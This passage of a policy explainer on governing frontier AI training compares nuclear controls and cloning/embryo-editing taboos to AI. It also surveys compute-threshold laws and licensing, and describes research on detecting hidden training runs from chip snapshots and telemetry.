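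The article in War on the Rocks adds that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Records used to check whether a country has kept to a training limit may also show how quickly it can assemble computing power and which sites do military work. As software for analysing these records improves, it will detect more violations, but it will also reveal more secrets, including from records collected years earlier, which gives the inspected country more reason to refuse. The article proposes monitoring that reveals only whether the country has complied, in a form that the country can check. Its author concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

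### How far the comparison holds

Uranium and chips are most alike in supply, though the supply of chips is easier to control. Many countries mine uranium, and several can enrich it, while the most advanced chips depend on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) rejects the overall analogy between AI and nuclear weapons but accepts that both need a finite physical input that few can obtain. It estimates that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

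Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI has no input that governments can really deny to others. They say that China may learn to make comparable chips and that smugglers are already getting around the controls. Export-control cases confirm the smuggling, but smugglers also got around the nuclear controls, and those controls still slowed A. Q. Khan's customers down. Smuggling alone therefore doesn't show that chip controls would fail. A bigger problem is that chip controls started late. Millions of advanced chips are already in use, and no international body tracked where they went.

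Frontier data centres are also conspicuous, as enrichment plants tend to be, though smaller clusters are much easier to miss.

States that violate the nuclear rules have been punished severely. Iran has endured years of sanctions and two bombing campaigns. It is hard to measure how much this deters other states, but fewer have nuclear weapons than many people expected. The National Security Archive notes that President Kennedy warned in 1963 of 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and there are nine today. This is partly because of alliances and because some governments never wanted a bomb. No terrorist group is known to have built one either. AI has no equivalent treaty, so a state that trains an enormous model today breaks no international rule, and other states have no agreed grounds for punishing it.

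The first objection to the comparison is that a data centre has more legitimate uses than a plant that makes bomb material. Klyman and Piliero point out that nuclear power stations don't require bomb-grade uranium or extracted plutonium, so inspectors can treat producing either as a warning sign. Countries also have no peaceful reason to hide an enrichment plant, as Baker observes, so a hidden one is incriminating in itself. A data centre may be training a chatbot, forecasting the weather or doing something forbidden, and its owner may have ordinary commercial reasons for not publicising it.

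Uranium also leaves traces. In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to cooperate with an inquiry into uranium particles that inspectors had found at undeclared sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Chips leave no such residue, so once someone has removed them from a site, inspectors can't take swabs there to find out what the chips were running.

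A more damaging difference is that anyone can copy a finished model. Nuclear controls can still work after a bomb design leaks, because whoever stole it still needs uranium, but someone who steals a model's weights avoids paying to train it. Horowitz and Kahn add that companies often have commercial reasons to spread their models widely, which no owner of bomb-grade uranium has.

A compute threshold would also need regular lowering, unlike a nuclear one. Critics think the IAEA's 25-kilogram figure is too high, but the physics that determines the true figure doesn't change. The compute needed to match a given model keeps falling, so a threshold set to catch dangerous training runs in 2026 would be far too high by 2030.

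Horowitz and Kahn also argue that a nuclear weapon is valuable even in its oldest and crudest form, because a country either has the bomb or doesn't, while an AI system's value depends on how well it performs. If that is right, a rogue actor with a model several years out of date gains little, and falling costs are less alarming. The argument is less convincing for a model that can help someone make a pathogen, because the crudest version that works may be enough, as with the bomb.

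According to Tom's Hardware, Jensen Huang of Nvidia called it stupid to compare his company's chips to atomic bombs, though he has a financial interest in the matter.

Baker defends a narrower version of the comparison. He limits it to training that needs thousands of specialised chips, and asks only whether governments could check an agreement they had already made. He thinks they could, if engineers first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing the owner's data, and if governments start with a limited system that they can expand quickly. Nuclear negotiators faced and overcame most of the same obstacles, such as the cost of inspections and the fear of spying. Nuclear inspectors began with research reactors and got wider powers only after Iraq had nearly built a bomb, and Baker wants the groundwork for AI in place before a similar scare.

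Hatz defends the analogy on different grounds, as a source of warnings as much as examples to follow. In the 1946 Baruch Plan, the United States proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to lock in the American lead. According to a study that Hatz reviews, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep everyone else out. The United States and China have no such understanding about AI. Researchers from both countries, including Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, are already working on how the two countries might verify one.

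## Human cloning and gene-edited babies as a comparison

Nuclear controls work partly because a bomb needs a material that few can make. Human cloning and embryo editing need little beyond what a good fertility clinic and a genetics laboratory already own, and no inspector tracks it. Restraint has depended on law, professional rules and public disgust, and it has mostly lasted for almost 30 years.

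People who want to halt AI development cite this record. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, more than 31,000 signatories asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They argued that society had paused other dangerous technologies before, including human cloning and changes to the human germline, the DNA that people pass on to their children. Max Tegmark, who runs the institute, made a similar argument in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025). He imagined the money he could make from a million improved clones of his interviewer, then asked how many clones the man had met in the street that day, implying that the potential profit had not led to human cloning.

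Critics reply that a single defector can break such a halt. The 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that the bans on cloning and germline editing may never end, but that a long ban on AI would probably need a world government to enforce it. Any country that broke the ban could become enormously rich. The essay compares this to tax havens, which governments have repeatedly failed to eliminate because each haven profits from being one.

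### Cloning after Dolly

Researchers at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. They removed the DNA from an egg, fused the egg with a cell from an adult sheep's udder, and placed the embryo in a surrogate mother. They announced the result the following February, and within weeks President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning. In January 1998, 19 European countries signed a protocol against it. Britain passed an emergency law in 2001, after a court found that its existing rules didn't cover cloned embryos. The US Congress never passed a ban, although the House of Representatives voted for one twice. The US has instead relied on the funding rule, state laws, and the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) claim that nobody may attempt human cloning without its permission.

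Governments also tried and failed to write a binding treaty, as UN News' *UN committee approves international declaration against human cloning* reports. Almost all of them opposed creating cloned babies, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research. They settled for the *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005), which is not binding, so a treaty isn't what has stopped human cloning. The General Assembly adopted the declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Opponents had already dismissed the text after an earlier committee vote, according to Times Higher Education's *UN resolution against human cloning lacks political weight, say opponents* (2005).

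A few people have claimed to break the taboo on human cloning. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. It promised independent DNA tests but never allowed them, and nobody has substantiated the claim. In 2009 the fertility specialist Panayiotis Zavos said he had put 11 cloned embryos into four women without achieving a lasting pregnancy. Nobody verified that claim either.

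In January 2018 scientists in Shanghai announced that they had cloned two macaque monkeys, so cloning a primate is possible. They used cells from a fetus and needed 79 embryos and 21 surrogates for two healthy births. They also tried cells from an adult, which anyone wanting to copy a living person would have to use. Those attempts used 181 embryos and 42 surrogates and produced two monkeys, both of which soon died.

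### Why the clones never came

In the late 1990s, many people thought human cloning was inevitable. In *the myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf reviewed the predictions in the technology magazine *Wired*. On its February 2001 cover, the magazine promised a human clone within 12 months. The physicist Richard Seed, who had announced that he would clone a human, wrote, "If I don't do it, someone else will." Tegmark says that the heads of AI companies privately tell him much the same about superintelligence.

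Karpf's explanation is that Seed and others pictured a lone genius breaking the rules, whereas laboratory science needs a team, money and many failures. Cloning Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts. At a university, a whole research group would have to deceive the board that reviews experiments on people, and falsify its annual reports, for a project that would probably fail. Exposure would end the careers of everyone involved. Private investors could have funded the work instead, but Karpf argues that they avoid basic research when nobody can estimate its odds of success.

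The monkey results suggest that a human attempt would require dozens of women to carry cloned embryos, that most would miscarry, and that some of the babies might die. A clinic that took part would risk its licence. Human cloning also offered less profit than Tegmark implies, because infertile couples have other treatments, and a clone is only an identical twin born decades later, who may turn out quite differently.

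Because all these obstacles were present at once, we can't tell from the record how much the taboo contributed. Cloning might have failed even without the taboo. But the bans also prevented practice that might have raised the success rate, so the technical difficulty is partly a result of the restraint. Embryo editing is a better test of the taboo, because by 2018 one determined scientist could do it.

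### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV. His team fertilised the women's eggs and treated the embryos with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene that most strains of HIV need to enter cells. One woman had twin girls in autumn 2018, and another woman gave birth to the third edited child the next year. The medical case was poor because clinics could already safely keep a father's HIV from reaching his child.

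Several scientists knew beforehand but did not raise a public alarm. Michael Deem, who had supervised He's doctorate at Rice University, told the Associated Press that he was present when couples gave their consent, though his lawyers later denied that he had done any research on people. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018. Mello replied that the project put the child's health at risk and that he would rather not hear more. Scientists at Stanford also knew of He's plans, and some say they tried to talk him out of them.

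Formal review failed because it relied on honest paperwork. Chinese guidelines had forbidden implanting edited embryos since 2003, but they set no criminal penalty, and the main check was approval by a hospital ethics committee. The court that later tried He Jiankui found that his team had forged the approval. The team had also sent other men to take the fathers' blood tests, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment. He had been on unpaid leave since February, and his university said it had not known about the work.

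Journalists found out about the experiment before any regulator did. He Jiankui entered the trial in China's public registry only in November 2018. Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* spotted the entry and published a story on 25 November. The Associated Press, which had already interviewed him, reported the births within hours. He Jiankui had prepared promotional videos and was due to speak that week at a gene-editing conference in Hong Kong. The secret came out quickly largely because he wanted the credit, and a scientist content to stay anonymous might have kept it for years.

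In December 2019 a Chinese court convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally, and sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000). China then made implanting an edited or cloned embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced in 2019 that he intended to produce more edited babies, but Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead. No births of edited babies outside He's project have been confirmed since, so the breach seems to have strengthened the taboo, at least for a while.

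### The companies that want to edit embryos

Hunt (2026) reports in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that germline editing is illegal in 70 countries. The main scientific argument against it has been safety, but that argument is getting weaker. CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA, and in embryos this has sometimes destroyed a whole chromosome. A newer method, base editing, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands.

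In June 2026 Dieter Egli and colleagues at Columbia University reported that they had used base editing on human embryos without causing that damage. In many embryos the change reached only some of the cells, and Egli said nobody would be using the method in clinics tomorrow. The journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2026) still welcomed the work in *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies*, called fears of a race of superbabies overblown, and noted that many genes together shape traits such as intelligence. Amander Clark, a Los Angeles biologist who took no part in the research, told Hunt that she had considered embryo editing a non-starter six years earlier but now thought it might one day be used in treatment.

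Investors have moved faster than clinics. Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced in October 2025 that it had raised $30 million to study embryo editing. Origin Genomics, in New York, tests its gene editors on stem cells taken from donated embryos that carry inherited diseases. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, showed reporters the laboratory for NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) but asked them to keep the address secret. One couple who donated embryos also invested in the company. The woman lost most of her large intestine at 13 because of a hereditary condition that leads to cancer, and the couple want children who won't inherit it.

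Neither company is known to have started a pregnancy. Since the end of 2015, Congress has forbidden the FDA to consider trials that use edited embryos. Tie hopes that Origin's data will persuade Congress to lift the ban, and lobbying against the rule is very different from what He did. But customers can travel, and Alta Charo, an emerita professor of law and bioethics, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism" to countries with looser laws. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, thinks the companies' real business is improving babies, which Tie denies for Origin.

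So the restraint is weakening, though the laws have barely changed. Eight years after He's disgrace, people can openly raise money for embryo editing and discuss it with reporters. A ban justified mainly by danger loses support as the technology gets safer, and perhaps it should. The ban on superintelligence that Tegmark and others demanded in 2025 could weaken similarly. It would last until scientists broadly agreed that the technology could be developed safely and the public strongly supported going ahead, so companies would have a strong incentive to persuade both groups.

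### Does it carry over to AI?

The history shows that people don't always build what is possible and profitable. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, observed that countries barely pursue human cloning or genetic modification, even though she thinks both would make them more competitive and no agreement between them requires restraint. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) mentions a surprising number of other promising technologies that governments and companies delayed or never built, although many people at the time thought them inevitable. Norms can therefore restrain people who have the equipment, but the norm against edited babies did nothing to stop He Jiankui until the children existed.

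Enforcing the norm only after a breach was tolerable for embryo editing. He Jiankui put three children at risk, along with any descendants they may have, but he didn't endanger everyone else. The next person to try would still have needed a clinic, a willing mother and nine months. Anyone who has a trained AI model's weights can copy them in minutes, so punishing the developer may come too late. If a single release could cause a catastrophe, as with Bostrom's pathogen, enforcing the norm only after a breach is not enough.

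The absence of known clones is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a cloned child would look like any other and nobody is testing for them. A few secret clones would make little difference to the world, so nobody has needed to look for them, but a secret AI system could matter a great deal.

The incentives also differ. A government that permitted genetic enhancement would wait 20 years for the children to grow up, while a better AI model can earn money within weeks. Companies with ample private funding are already racing to build advanced AI, which was never true of cloning. This limits how well Karpf can use the cloning story to reject claims that human-level AI is inevitable. AI also doesn't inspire the same disgust. Millions of people use it at work, and researchers gain prestige by making it more capable. Thousands of people signed the 2023 letter, but no leading developer announced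 a pause in response.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, rather than human cloning, as a precedent. At Asilomar, biologists who had halted some experiments on recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. That is closer to the six-month pause the institute wanted, but it is a less helpful model for a permanent ban because the biologists expected to resume their work.

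Defenders of the analogy can reasonably point to the number of people a large AI project needs. The credits for GPT-4 list more than 200. If training a forbidden model could end a career or lead to prison, many engineers would refuse, and those who agreed would have to trust one another to keep it secret for months. Norms already have some effect. Connor Leahy had his copy of GPT-2 ready but decided not to publish it after other researchers talked to him.

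This pressure works best on companies in countries that enforce the ban. It would do much less to restrain a government that honours its engineers for the same work, or a few people retraining an open-weight model. The 2023 essay on an indefinite pause suggests that training human-level AI may eventually take only about 10^24 FLOP, or roughly $1 million at 2023 prices. A project that cheap might need no more people than He Jiankui's did.

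Even where the pressure works, people who disapprove have to tell someone who can act. Mello objected in April 2018, about half a year before the twins' birth, but he raised his objection only with He Jiankui. A World Health Organization committee later recommended a channel for reporting illegal or unethical gene editing. AI whistleblowers would need a similar channel, along with protection from retaliation by their employers.

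## Laws and licences for training above a compute threshold

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, bars AI companies from punishing safety staff who tell the state's attorney general that their company's work poses a catastrophic danger. The law took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Legislators in New York and the European Union have also adopted compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which legal duties begin.

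### Four laws compared

President Biden introduced the first compute threshold in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a less strict bill, SB 53, a year later. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

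| Law | Threshold | Who reports, and what | Penalty | How the authority would learn of a silent developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | 10^26 FLOP | Developers reported planned and current training, security measures and safety tests. Owners of very large clusters reported their size and location. | None in the order itself | From the cluster's owner, if that was a different company |
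| EU AI Act (these duties began in August 2025) | 10^25 FLOP | Developers notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | From its own inquiries or a warning from its scientific advisers |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 10^26 FLOP | All developers report at a model's release, and report critical incidents within 15 days. Large ones also publish a safety framework and send in summaries of risk assessments. | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | From whistleblowers or the public |
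| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 FLOP | Much the same as in California, but within 72 hours for critical incidents. Large developers also register. | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations, plus $1,000 a day for not registering, for large developers only | From whistleblowers, the public, or a name missing from the published list of registered companies |

In both states, a "large" developer is one that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliated companies.

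Under European law, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk" (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*), but the developer can contest this. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it judges the model's capabilities to be high enough.

Biden's order had a second threshold for data centres able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second. In H100s, that is

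10^20 ÷ (990 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 chips

A cluster at the reporting threshold, with a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP per second, would finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days at 40% of that speed. The duty to report clusters therefore covered only the very largest sites.

New York is now setting up its enforcement. It opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). DIGIT, an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, will receive the reports. A week after the portal opened, the state's attorney general, Letitia James, created a unit to enforce AI laws. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) notes that her office has encouraged AI workers to come forward with complaints. The state can act against companies that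 don't register, though a spokesperson declined to explain how, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois will begin applying a similar law in 2027, with independent audits of companies' compliance.

The American fines are small. New York's legislature cut its maximum fines by 90%, so a first violation now costs at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and later ones at most $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed, which would cost $140 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed. The maximum fine for a first violation would add less than 1% to that cost. In the EU, a company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined $300 million.

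Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. The Trump administration has tried to override state laws through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, but none of these is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A House bill called the FRONTIER Act would apply to developers above 10^26 FLOP. The original version would have barred states from adding their own duties in areas such as incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors announced a redraft that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

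### Asking permission first

All four laws require the company to report, but they let it train without waiting for permission. Under licensing, the developer needs permission before training starts, and an unlicensed run is illegal even if the model turns out to be harmless.

New York comes closest to licensing training, with a registration requirement enforced by a daily fine. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the company must renew it at least every two years. None of the required information concerns the model, and the act gives DIGIT no power to reject a training plan.

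Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an actual licence in September 2023. Their outline for a federal law would have created an independent oversight body:

- **Who applies:** companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, with GPT-4 as the example, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition.
- **What they show:** information about the model, and working programmes for managing risk, testing before release, controlling training data and reporting harm.
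- **How the body checks:** it could audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules.

The senators gave no figure for compute and didn't settle whether a company would need the licence before training or only before release. If the licence covered training, a company refused one could not lawfully begin, and the licensing body would presumably need a way to hear appeals. Congress never enacted the outline.

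The main argument for licensing is that it applies before training starts, whereas an incident report may reach the regulator only after someone has copied the model. Licensing also simplifies enforcement, because a prosecutor would only need to prove that a large run took place without a licence, not what the model could do. Chip sellers and cloud companies, which have no reason to protect a rogue developer, could ask to see the licence before supplying a customer. Their checks would have to be better than the ethics review faced by the gene-editing researcher He Jiankui, whose team got past it with a forged approval.

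Critics worry that licences would protect the companies that already have them. Large firms can pay for lawyers and withstand delays, and they have the most influence over what the regulator demands. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an agency to license the most capable models. Some people saw this as public-spirited, and others as an attempt to keep competitors out. At 10^26 FLOP the worry seems exaggerated, because a newcomer who can spend $140 million on one run can also pay for an application. It is much more serious at a lower threshold such as 10^24 FLOP, the limit in one proposed international ban. The computation for a run of that size costs about $1.4 million, so applicants would include university laboratories and small start-ups.

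A licensing law could cover models that are trained abroad but sold or used in the country, which partly answers the other common objection, that developers would move abroad. The RAISE Act applies to any frontier model that operates in New York, wherever the company trained it, and the EU's rules apply to models on the European market. But the threat of losing a market would not deter a developer who never intends to sell the model.

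Dean Ball makes a related objection in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written shortly after the veto of SB 1047. He expects attempts to control AI development to turn out like the war on drugs and drive much of the work into hiding. That could happen, but drugs are cheap to make in small batches and have millions of buyers. Frontier training is still expensive and large-scale, so Ball's comparison applies much better to models that can be trained on a modest cluster than to frontier models.

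### Why regulators count compute

Legislators worry about capability, but nobody can measure the capability of a model that doesn't exist yet, so they use training compute as a stand-in. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, gives several reasons for this choice. More training compute generally produces a more capable model, though with occasional surprises. Compute is also a number that a regulator can check against records after training, while people can dispute what "advanced" or "dangerous" means.

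A developer can also work it out in advance. Suppose a company plans a model with 400 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens of training text. The formula C = 6ND gives

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

so the company knows before it switches on a single chip that SB 53 will apply.

The threshold also exempts almost all academics and small companies, because they can't afford 10^26 FLOP. Legislators can therefore put heavy duties on a handful of firms without inspecting everyone who trains a model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act reserve the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so smaller firms avoid those duties even above the threshold.

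Ball thinks a compute threshold was a reasonable way to get a few leading companies to tell the government about their plans, which he takes to be the purpose of Biden's order. He objects to using a threshold for anything lasting or costly.

### What the count misses

As algorithms improve, developers can train equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses more of the models it was meant to cover. DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4 on most tests, though it was trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on important benchmarks 18 months after its release.

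There are good reasons both to raise a fixed compute threshold and to lower it. Computing gets cheaper, so more small companies cross the threshold each year, and raising it would spare them. But a given dangerous capability also takes less compute each year, so the threshold would have to be lowered to catch it. SB 1047 would in effect have raised its threshold as prices fell, because its final version covered a new model only if training took more than 10^26 FLOP and that compute cost more than $100 million. At $2 a chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million. If that price fell by another 30%, some runs above 10^26 FLOP would cost less than $100 million, and the bill would not have covered them.

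California has so far chosen to make its rules follow the frontier. Each year from January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions so that they apply to models and developers at the frontier. As the largest runs grow, these updates will tend to raise the threshold, which is the wrong direction for a danger that arises at a fixed level of capability, such as help with a pathogen. The California Legislature acknowledged this problem in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

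Revision also takes time, because the Department of Technology can only recommend changes and the legislature has to act. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, criticised a federal proposal to override state rules for three years, calling that period "a lifetime in AI". Even at the slowest published rate of algorithmic progress, about 3x a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls about 27-fold in three years.

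Another gap is that SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only general-purpose models. Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, but neither law has an equivalent.

The newer American laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, count the original training run and any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer adds, so they no longer overlook post-training, as some critics say compute thresholds do. They do not count the computation a model performs when somebody uses it. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10^14 operations. If the model first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as much computation and often gives a much better answer, but its training total stays the same. Ball thought that OpenAI's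 first reasoning models, released as o1 in September 2024, would probably have fallen outside SB 1047.

Caputo made the broader version of this argument in January 2025. He thought pretraining might be reaching its limits, partly because suitable text was running out, and that laws based on its scale would become less effective just as progress shifted to other methods. Training runs kept growing, and Grok 4, which xAI released six months later, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. But the growing use of reasoning has weakened the link between training compute and what a model can do, as he expected.

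Pistillo and colleagues accept much of this. They want the threshold to work as a filter, with a way of updating it. A regulator would use compute to pick out the models worth testing, then use the test results to decide what the developer has to do. The EU's power to classify a model by its capabilities is a step in this direction, and so is a new centre at Binghamton University in New York that will evaluate advanced systems independently. This is a good approach for companies that cooperate. Regulators still need the compute estimate before training, when there is nothing to test, but the tests can correct it afterwards.

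A secret developer won't offer its model for testing, however, so better tests do nothing to find it.

### Who tells the government?

Under all of these laws, the developer calculates its own training compute to determine whether the duties apply to it, and no authority measures the figure independently. A company with customers, investors and thousands of employees takes a real risk if it lies, because any of them might find out. A rogue developer has usually already decided to break the law, so a reporting duty is unlikely to deter it.

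In California and New York, developers also don't have to publish a transparency report until they release a model to others, so somebody who trains a model in secret and keeps it never has to publish one. Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but a small group would not have to. Only large developers can be fined under either law, so a small group would not face a fine for ignoring the duties that do apply to it. The revenue test that spares start-ups from paperwork also exempts a well-funded group with nothing to sell. European fines have no minimum revenue requirement.

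Actors who take over an existing model are even harder to reach. The American definitions depend on how much compute a person has used or intends to use, so somebody who retrains a downloaded model for a few hundred dollars appears to fall outside them. A company whose weights were stolen would have to report the theft as a critical safety incident only if it led to death, injury or another listed harm, and by then the warning would be of little use. The laws do more to prevent theft, because large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights, and the attorney general can seek a fine if they fail to follow their own framework.

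These laws mostly don't cover governments either. The RAISE Act defines a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organisation, and the EU exempts military systems. Even without these exclusions, a state that wanted to train a dangerous model would write the laws that applied to it.

The reports are more useful as an early warning. If a frontier company tells California that its newest model can give serious help with a biological weapon, officials learn of the capability before cheaper models have it. They could use that time to prepare, as Heim and others have urged, and could ask the company not to publish the weights. These steps may reduce the harm a rogue developer can do later, though they do not help locate one.

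Officials would mostly have to depend on tips to find a developer that didn't report its training. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, though California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff who report a violation. Large developers must also let safety staff raise concerns anonymously inside the company. These measures could expose a secret project at an established company, where many people would see the bills and the chips. They would help much less against a few people who trust one another and have no safety staff.

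In its yearly review, the Department of Technology must also consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is above the threshold. Outsiders can now estimate the training compute of well-known models from what companies publish, but they would have no such information about an unannounced run.

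## Detecting training inside a known data centre

Inspectors could check a developer's reported training compute if the chips kept a record of their own work. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a scheme around such records, and much of the later research starts from it. (Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The scheme has four parts:

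1. Firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip, occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove which run produced the weights in a snapshot.
3. Inspectors read the logs of a sample of chips and ask the developer to match every snapshot to a run it has declared.
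4. Governments follow chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a large stock outside the system.

Under Shavit's scheme, a snapshot of a model's weights that matches no declared training run is evidence of hidden training. The scheme does not cover consumer devices. It is meant to let inspectors make these checks without learning the details of a company's models or data. In 2023, proving that a snapshot came from a declared run was still an unsolved technical problem.

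### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't need to read every chip. If a share *p* of the chips did hidden work and inspectors check *k* chips at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the guilty chips is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose 1% of the chips did hidden work and inspectors make 300 checks:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The number of checks depends on the share of chips doing hidden work, so a run of a given size is harder to find in a larger fleet. For the thousand-chip run in the earlier example:

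| Chips under inspection | Share doing hidden work | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 29 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 299 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 2,995 |

Even the last figure is manageable, because it comes to about ten checks a day over the 290 days that the run would take.

The formula assumes that a check always recognises hidden work when it encounters it. If checks recognised it only half the time, 300 of them would have about a 78% chance of finding a 1% share. Shavit's snapshots would make the checks very reliable, but they need firmware that the chip's owner can't tamper with. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) points out that such firmware doesn't exist yet. Several experiments in 2026 therefore tested whether inspectors can recognise training from signals that chips already give off.

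### Routine readings from the chip

Nvidia's chips report temperature, power draw, memory use and other readings, which operators use to maintain their machines. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs and 352 were inference (using a finished model). The rest were other work, such as video rendering or cryptocurrency mining.

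They then built a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to tell training from everything else. It was right 98.2% of the time on runs it had not seen before, and more than 99% of the time on a type of chip missing from its examples, so a regulator wouldn't need to retrain it for every new chip. The readings contain nothing about the model's weights or data, which makes them easier for companies to accept than an inspection of their code.

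Training stands out partly because it takes about three times as much computation as running the model on the same text. The extra work is the backward step, which is included in C = 6ND. An operator can move or reduce this work, but can't train without it.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool their own classifier. Over five rounds, they invented 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier after each round. Once it had examples of a disguise, it caught every run that used it. It did worst on new disguises designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, catching between 43% and 87% of them. They compare these cases to a developer stealing the regulator's detector and building its workload around the detector's weaknesses. A regulator would therefore have to guard its detector closely and keep updating it.

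When training ran on several chips at once, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it, even when it was disguised in a way the classifier had not been trained on. This result matters more than the single-chip one because large models are trained on many chips. But the tests used at most eight chips in one machine, far fewer than a real run would use.

These figures hold only if the readings are genuine. If a rogue developer rents its chips, the cloud provider controls the machine and can collect the readings itself. A developer that owns its chips could report false readings. To prevent that, Rahman and Tajdari want chips that protect the readings from tampering, sign them with a secret key, and run only approved monitoring software. Until manufacturers build such chips, the method is much more useful against developers that rent their chips than against those that own them.

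### A sensor the owner doesn't control

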